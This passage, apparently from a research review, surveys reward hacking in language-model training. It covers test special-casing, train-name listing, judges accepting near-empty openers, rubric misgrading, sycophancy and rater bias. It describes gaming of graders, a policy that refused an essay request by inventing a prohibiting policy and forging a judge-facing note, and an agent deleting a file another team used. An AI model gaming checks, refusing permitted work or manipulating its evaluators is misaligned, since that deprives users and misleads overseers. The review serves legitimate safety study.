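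Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. V3 then learned mainly from demonstrations, and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but their later training also differed in other ways. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

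Simple repairs to the environment, such as removing access to files containing the answers, lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. However, some models that had hardly ever used exploits did so more often on harder versions of the tasks.

### What training adds

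Coding agents may fit their work to tests for reasons other than training, such as an ambiguous prompt, so comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence of training's effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) made this comparison for four pairs of openly available models, using eight situations in which the model could score well by doing something its users would not want. Some were programming problems with one wrong test. In every pair, the later model exploited the scoring more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on tasks that involved coding and 43% on the others, which is consistent with training that relied heavily on mathematics and code. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes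 could not get far enough into a task to exploit it. The paper also cites Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 special-cased programming problems partly because training had rewarded it for doing so.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of causation, from an experiment that changed only the grader. It used logic puzzles in which the model reads a description of several trains and their cars, is told which trains go east and which go west, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it labels them all correctly. A model can therefore earn full reward by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining the difference. Some models disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it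 has car 0_1 or car 1_1", and so on through all the eastbound trains.

Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames every train and car but leaves colors and other attributes unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps each, using the usual checker to reward one copy and the renaming checker to reward the other.

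When the usual checker gave the reward, the two checkers' scores moved together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the renaming checker's score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. When the renaming checker gave the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Adding more trains to the puzzle would not have prevented the gap, because the model could have added them to its list. The renaming checker worked because it tested for a property that all real rules have and the lists lack.

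Some released models took the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 did so on 4 of all 1,000 puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never did so, but Olmo 3.1, which had the same training followed by more reinforcement learning, did so 13 times. Models trained without reinforcement learning against a checker never took the shortcut, although Helff and colleagues had to presume which training methods OpenAI had used.

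### Why weak tests sometimes do little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found much less damage. It compared two sets of tests for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks: the original tests, about three per task, and automatically generated ones, about 105 per task. All other settings were the same, and each set was used in five runs of 400 steps.

The original tests gave the policy 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the larger suite did. But on new tasks, the policy trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse than the one trained on the larger suite, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of false positives stayed flat over those 400 steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, though a rise of about four points could have gone undetected in the runs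 with one of them.

Part of the explanation is that the accepted wrong programs contained honest mistakes like `leap_a`. A search for signs of hacking in them found none. On the task with the largest persistent stream of false positives, all 55 programs with genuine errors differed from each other. Untrained models already made the same sorts of mistakes. Listing trains by name works on every puzzle, but a policy can't carry a mistake of this kind over to other tasks.

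The rewards also did little to push the policy toward wrong programs. They favored only wrong programs in groups where every passing program was wrong. For the Qwen model, these made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program.

Task difficulty also seems to matter, and it may explain why stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* but tended to cheat more in *ImpossibleBench*. A strong model can often solve a hard task honestly, so it needs shortcuts less, but when no honest solution can pass, its ability only helps it find a way to cheat. In the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts at the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited a model judge only on hard problems.

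The length of a task has a similar effect. The Python tasks needed only a few lines of code, so three tests covered a fair amount of what could go wrong, whereas three tests of a compiler would cover almost nothing.

Special-casing also depends on knowing the expected outputs. The train puzzles put every label in the prompt, and the compiler agent could run all the visible test programs. What agents believe about the tests may matter too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents based on six leading models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before the agents could see one another's submissions, 33% cheated. Hiding the tests makes special-casing much harder but doesn't help with honest mistakes on inputs that the tests omit.

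Honest mistakes are not always harmless. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes training Nvidia models for mathematics and programming, reports a sudden drop in accuracy midway through training, after the developers added problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. They had not filtered these problems, so other defects may have contributed. In a separate experiment, they found that tests that rejected correct programs also did harm. The reassuring results come from short tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may find shortcuts in weak tests that these models never tried.

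### Answer checkers and proof checkers

Answer checkers reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. These were most often rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

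*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that even carefully written rules miss some equivalent expressions and have trouble with units. If the answer key has "3 hours", for example, a checker may well reject "180 minutes".

The error rate also depends heavily on which answers researchers test. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a standard checker called math-verify agreed with the true labels on only 5.95% of 168 cases, while o3, used as a model judge, agreed on 94.05%. Those percentages correspond to 10 and 158 cases, which add up to 168, so the set appears to consist of cases on which the two graders disagreed. The checker's score is therefore weak evidence of how it does on ordinary answers.

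We expect a policy trained with such a checker to learn formatting habits, such as leaving out units or writing fractions a particular way. The switch to Chinese that Egashira and colleagues saw was an extreme case. Such habits may annoy users, but they don't make the answers wrong. Slower learning is the larger problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model reached 51.82% accuracy with an ordinary checker and 54.46% after the researchers corrected the checker's wrongful rejections.

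Answer checkers have some false positives, and an ordinary programming mistake can create a consistent one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a checker that takes the first number in a response as the answer. If the correct answer is 12, a response that begins "There are 12 cases to consider" would pass whatever its conclusion. Gupta and Joshi mention another checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. That error is just as consistent but much harder to exploit, because the policy must almost solve the problem to benefit from it.

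To have a proof checked in a formal language such as Lean, someone must first translate the problem into a formal statement. The model then writes a proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the rules of logic. But, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel cannot check whether the statement is a faithful translation of the problem.

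Suppose a problem concerns three different positive whole numbers with a certain sum, and the translator mistakenly enters the sum as 5. No such numbers exist, since the smallest possible sum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the statement is vacuously true whatever its conclusion, and a model could prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics. A different mistake could make the statement false, and then even a model that had solved the original problem would receive no reward.

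Mistakes like these are common enough to affect training. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings and proved 398 of them mechanically. The findings included vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. The risk is greater when a system automatically translates a model's answers before trying to prove them. One such system had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. A policy trained against such a system could learn to write answers that the system tends to translate into something easier to prove.

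### How often current models cheat

By late 2026, some leading models rarely took shortcuts in independent tests, while others still did so often. The AI security company Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed results for 20 models in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

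Gray Swan's measure covers more than fitting work to tests. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The tracker also records only how finished models behave, so it has no information about the graders used to train them. A developer might get a low rate by repairing its tests, or by leaving them unchanged and penalizing the cheating that a separate monitor caught.

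## What model judges let through: text with the marks of a good answer

A test suite runs a program, but a model judge usually has only the text from which to infer whether the work is good. In most of the writing it learned from, correct solutions set out their steps, thorough answers were long, and sound medical advice mentioned seeing a doctor. A wrong response can also have these features and earn the reward because of them.

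Rewording a response can show how much of its score came from the wording. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained, so much of the gain had depended on how the steps were worded. In another experiment in the survey, a process reward model supplied the reward for whole answers, and the policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

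Unlike answer checkers, model judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi found that a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on one mathematics benchmark. One exception is a reward model built for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### Judges that have the right answer

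Judging should be easiest when the judge has a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response matches it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such judges with ten responses that contained no answer: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, the openers "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to thousands of questions from five benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to general science. They instructed the general-purpose judges to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

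| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Near-empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how often it accepts near-empty responses. The judge in the table that accepted the most did so more than 13 times as often as the judge that accepted the fewest, but their accuracy differed by only about three percentage points. An audit that uses ordinary answers would miss the problem, because models rarely submit near-empty responses such as a single colon. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

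Zhao and colleagues found the weakness when a training run went wrong. They were training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", and nearly all its other responses were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. Many ordinary solutions begin with such an opener, so the model probably only had to learn to stop early.

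Chance also affects whether a policy finds the trick. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which five of ten otherwise identical runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges can accept a blank space, despite having the right answer, because they solve the problem themselves, find that their solution matches the reference, and answer yes without properly considering the response. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. They also found that the rate of false positives did not fall steadily as judges got larger. Among Qwen judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, those with 7 and 14 billion had few false positives and good accuracy, while the two largest accepted more near-empty responses.

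To test the explanation, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder mathematics benchmark, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-domain questions. A judge cannot solve a question it has not seen, so the acceptances that remained must have another cause.

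On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and the word "Solution" 90.5% of the time, so the content of the response hardly mattered. On problems from a difficult competition, it accepted the blank only 17.9% of the time but "Solution" 90.9% of the time. A possible explanation is that the judge relies on its own solution when the problem is easy, and on how the response looks when the problem is too hard for it to solve. Llama-3-70B did not show this pattern, and accepted the blank over 90% of the time even on the competition problems.

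Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is an unreliable remedy. Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, perhaps because reasoning led the judge to solve the problem. For Llama models, the same change lowered the rate on most benchmarks.

Training the judge on examples of the trick worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses, none of which had been in its training data, and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against this judge, but Li and colleagues trained policies against one they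 had hardened in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi report that this fix prevented the collapses and cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. But a new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Judges that misapply a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often use rubric judges, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined how policies exploit them in medicine and science. For each prompt, the rubric has criteria k = 1, 2, …, each with a weight w_k, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge sets g_k to 1 if it finds that the criterion holds and to 0 if not. The reward is

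$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns credit for each desirable thing it does and each undesirable thing it avoids, and its total score is between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose somebody asks how to take iron tablets, and the rubric has three criteria. Stating that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron is worth 5. Stating that coffee hinders absorption and advising the user to take the tablets at a different time is worth 3. Recommending more than the stated dose has a weight of −2. A response that mentions vitamin C, leaves out coffee and recommends the stated dose earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits it with the advice about coffee, it earns 1.0. (In the actual training data, all the weights were positive.)

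The researchers trained four policies from the same Qwen model, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each pair, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded one policy during training, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the other. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, was the reference grader, whose scores were never used as reward. The training judges and the panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in their scores came from the graders.

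The main measure compares each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier. It takes the criteria that the training judge newly credits and calculates the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
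| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, 10.3% of the weak medical judge's verdicts were wrong credits. At the first measurement, the share was almost four times as high among the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy. The share also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points with larger starting models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

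Some of the rise may be due to chance, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, random variation in its responses and in the judge's verdicts will account for more of the new credits. But scores on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, support the view that quality declined. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

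The panel also makes mistakes. Its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts typically agree with each other. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts just as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong runs may have been deserved.

To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers had a language model describe and sort 53,447 wrong credits. Almost all fell into three groups of similar size. The table illustrates each group with the coffee criterion from the invented rubric above.

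| Failure | Share | How the judge errs | Example of a response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | It gives full credit when only part of the criterion holds | States that coffee hinders absorption but gives no advice on timing |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | It fills in something the response never states | Advises taking the tablets well apart from coffee but gives no reason |
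| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | It accepts a related claim or the right general topic | Advises cutting down on coffee in order to sleep better |

In one real case of a partial compound, the criterion required an explanation of at least three separate items, but the judge accepted a response that only gave several examples. In a real case of treating the implicit as explicit, the judge accepted a response that made the required recommendation but didn't explain why it was necessary. In a case of imprecise verification, the judge matched the general topic and didn't check for the specific claim.

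The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies produced more and more text that almost met the rubric, and the judges gave it credit for meeting it. The policies don't seem to have discovered a special trick, as the one that wrote "Thought Process:" did.

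Checking each checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable the policy considered those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

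The logarithms are averages per token. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write if it were shown the rubric. With the weak judges, Δ stopped improving partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, but the weak judges' own scores kept rising to the end. In all four runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's scores was at least 0.91.

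The same test showed that the policies could already write much better answers. The untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, no checkpoint of the medical policy trained with the weak judge scored above 0.38.

### Good judges with a poor rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can reward a bad response if the rubric leaves out something important. To separate this problem from judge error, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared responses from the untrained model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the responses twice, once using the rubric and once judging overall quality without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality. Since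 the same models made both comparisons, a stronger judge would not have closed the gap.

Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what went wrong:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
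| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a certain fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. This imbalance is natural, because a rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should include but can hardly list every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria for including something that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for avoiding faults that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

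The responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the "containing" criteria made more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was about the same. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it wrote more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

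The comparison without a rubric was not neutral either, because the judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, fully accurate response to a longer one with several mistakes. That standard is reasonable for medicine, but it counts against the kind of response that the training had encouraged. Human experts did not repeat the comparison.

A developer can switch to a better judge if the policy is exploiting the judge's mistakes, but needs a better rubric if the policy is exploiting gaps in the rubric. Both problems can occur together. The medical policy's overall rating fell with both judges, and it fell more than twice as much with the weak judge as with the strong one.

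### Which biases a policy finds

Real judges have many biases at once, and it is hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they added one known bias at a time. An ordinary rubric judge scored each response. A second judge checked for a particular habit, and responses that showed it received a bonus of 0.5:

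$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times b, \qquad b = 1 \text{ if the habit is present, otherwise } 0$$

The habits were using particular words, adding blessings or good wishes, praising the response itself, and following a set format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each habit in two domains, healthcare and instruction following. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the habit had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

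They also measured how closely each habit went with good work at the beginning. The odds ratio divides the odds of the habit in successful responses by its odds in unsuccessful ones:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{success}) \,/\, P(\text{no habit} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{failure}) \,/\, P(\text{no habit} \mid \text{failure})}$$

If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain a blessing, the odds ratio is 0.25/0.111, or about 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the habit is equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful responses.

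| Habit | Domain | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Healthcare | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Healthcare | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Healthcare | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessings | Instructions | – | Never |
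| Set format | Healthcare | – | Never |

Within each domain, the higher a habit's odds ratio, the sooner the policy exploited it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a habit found in good responses spreads because training reinforces everything in a successful response. The bonus for a habit that goes with poor work has to make up for the lower rubric score. Egashira and colleagues' trigger phrases followed much the same pattern.

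The two biases that the policy never exploited were probably too rare in their domains for it to come across them. A response to a request for formatted text, for instance, has little reason to include a blessing. This would fit the idea of exposure, but the odds ratio does not account for how common a habit is, and the two influences are hard to separate with only six dated runs of one model.

Once a policy had started to exploit a habit, the share of responses showing it usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The set format spread more slowly. It was also harder for the untrained model, which produced the format in 66% of attempts when asked, compared with at least 95% for each of the other habits. A larger bonus did not make the format spread faster, and going from 20% to 30% of responses took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A difficult pattern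 can therefore spread slowly even when the judge rewards it generously.

Self-praise did the most damage and took the longest to appear, so a short trial run could miss it. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It also scored lowest on a test of following instructions.

A judge that reads one response at a time cannot easily notice such a drift. Wang and colleagues found that monitors examining each step of the training logs separately missed three of the six cases, while an agent that could compare early responses with late ones detected all six. The agent's estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps.

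### Judges that give an overall score

For general requests, a judge may have neither a reference nor a rubric, only broad instructions to assess how helpful, accurate and harmless a response is. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of such a judge, one that gave its score immediately and one that reasoned first.

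The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses.

The judges that did not reason failed at every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies ended up with the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model and rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B also failed to prevent it.

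With reasoning judges, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that the platform's policy prohibited writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the refusal had been correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. All 100 responses that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

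The trick combines several errors. Judges have learned that refusing a forbidden request is good behavior. The false ending makes the rest look like someone else's comment, and the invented policy changes the standard the judge applies to the refusal. Liu and colleagues had already included warnings about such manipulation in the judge's instructions. They tried several more aimed at this pattern, but the trick still worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

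The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which the public benchmark Arena-Hard uses to compare a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the refusing policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models did much worse with the strategy.

A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses learned a different strategy. It added requirements to the user's request, all of which its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real wishes and marked down the other response for ignoring them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

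The small judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses, which could explain why the refusals fooled it as well. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those examples, the policies fooled only the judge they were trained against. The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary responses gave little indication of this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

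A strong model used only for measurement can therefore share the weakness it is meant to detect. The same could be true of the panel in the rubric experiments. Wang and colleagues saw a milder case on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Their policy that learned to praise itself on instruction tasks was clearly worse at following instructions than the policy trained without a bonus, but it scored 10.5 against the other's 8.5.

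### Whether such text is persuasive

Model judges sometimes accept text that would not persuade a reader. Persuasive text normally gives reasons or at least appears to, and a colon does neither. A judge that accepted a colon as an answer may have only confirmed that the reference answer was right, without evaluating the response. The invented policies are closer to forged instructions than to argument. A user who asked for an essay and got a refusal would know at once that the request had failed.

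In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested whether people also prefer text that a model judge scores highly. They trained a small Qwen model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge compared each line with what a person had written, and rewarded similar meaning and complete information. Rewards rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the model could reason first. Two people then compared the model's lines with the human ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. The untrained model's line won 36.5% of the time, while the judge-trained models never won, with or without reasoning. Their replies were long and sycophantic, with needless affirmations and side details. The judge had only 3 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have been harder to mislead.

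The word fits the rubric-trained medical answers better. They covered more of the topic and included more disclaimers than the untrained model's answers, and their errors were scattered through a long text. A doctor might spot the false claims, but a patient could easily take the length and the disclaimers as signs of care.

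## What human raters let through: confident tone, agreement and polish

People who rate responses usually have only minutes for each one and no answer key, and checking a fact takes much longer than noticing how well a text reads. They therefore rely partly on what they can see at once, such as whether the response is fluent and thorough, whether it sounds confident, and whether it agrees with what they or the user already believe. These cues often point to a good response, since people who know a subject tend to write about it with more assurance than people who don't.

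Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had paid online workers check 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the error checkers agreed at 0.94 on whether a response had refused a request, but only at 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

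The workers who marked errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair.

### Confident answers hide errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, like an expert. Workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked some of the responses themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

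| Tone | Responses in which workers marked a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers thought the cautious responses were the least accurate, but the researchers found them the most accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The workers found errors in the cautious responses at more than half the researchers' rate, but in the authoritative ones at less than a tenth of it. The researchers checked at most about 60 responses per tone and knew what they were testing, so the ranking of the tones is less certain than the finding that the workers missed many errors.

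More assertive responses also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation may exist because good answers naturally sound assertive. The workers also preferred longer responses, until the text began to repeat itself.

A first impression can also affect how raters judge the details. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though the truth of a statement does not depend on the prompt. Raters may similarly mark fewer errors in a response that makes a good impression.

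### What raters choose

Most preference data consists of choices between two responses, and in these choices raters favor confident language less than the ratings above might suggest. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the datasets behind a public reward model for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters preferred plain statements with neither, so their bias was against doubt more than in favor of certainty.

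Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often, but on openings that expressed doubt only about 10% of the time. A model that stops hedging therefore sounds confident to users even if it never says it is sure.

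Raters also tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy when it is unwarranted. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and then calculated how well each feature predicted which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

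The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and asked people to choose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. People mostly preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The raters could not use the internet, and the agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. The raters were judging replies to other people's misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. Some presumably believed the false argument.

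More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is choosing. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user's claims. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more than the other response, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

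| Dataset | Who chose | Margin for agreement, all claims | Margin, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the part of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries, for a study of differing values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

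In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Raters are correct to reward agreement in those cases, but a model might still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

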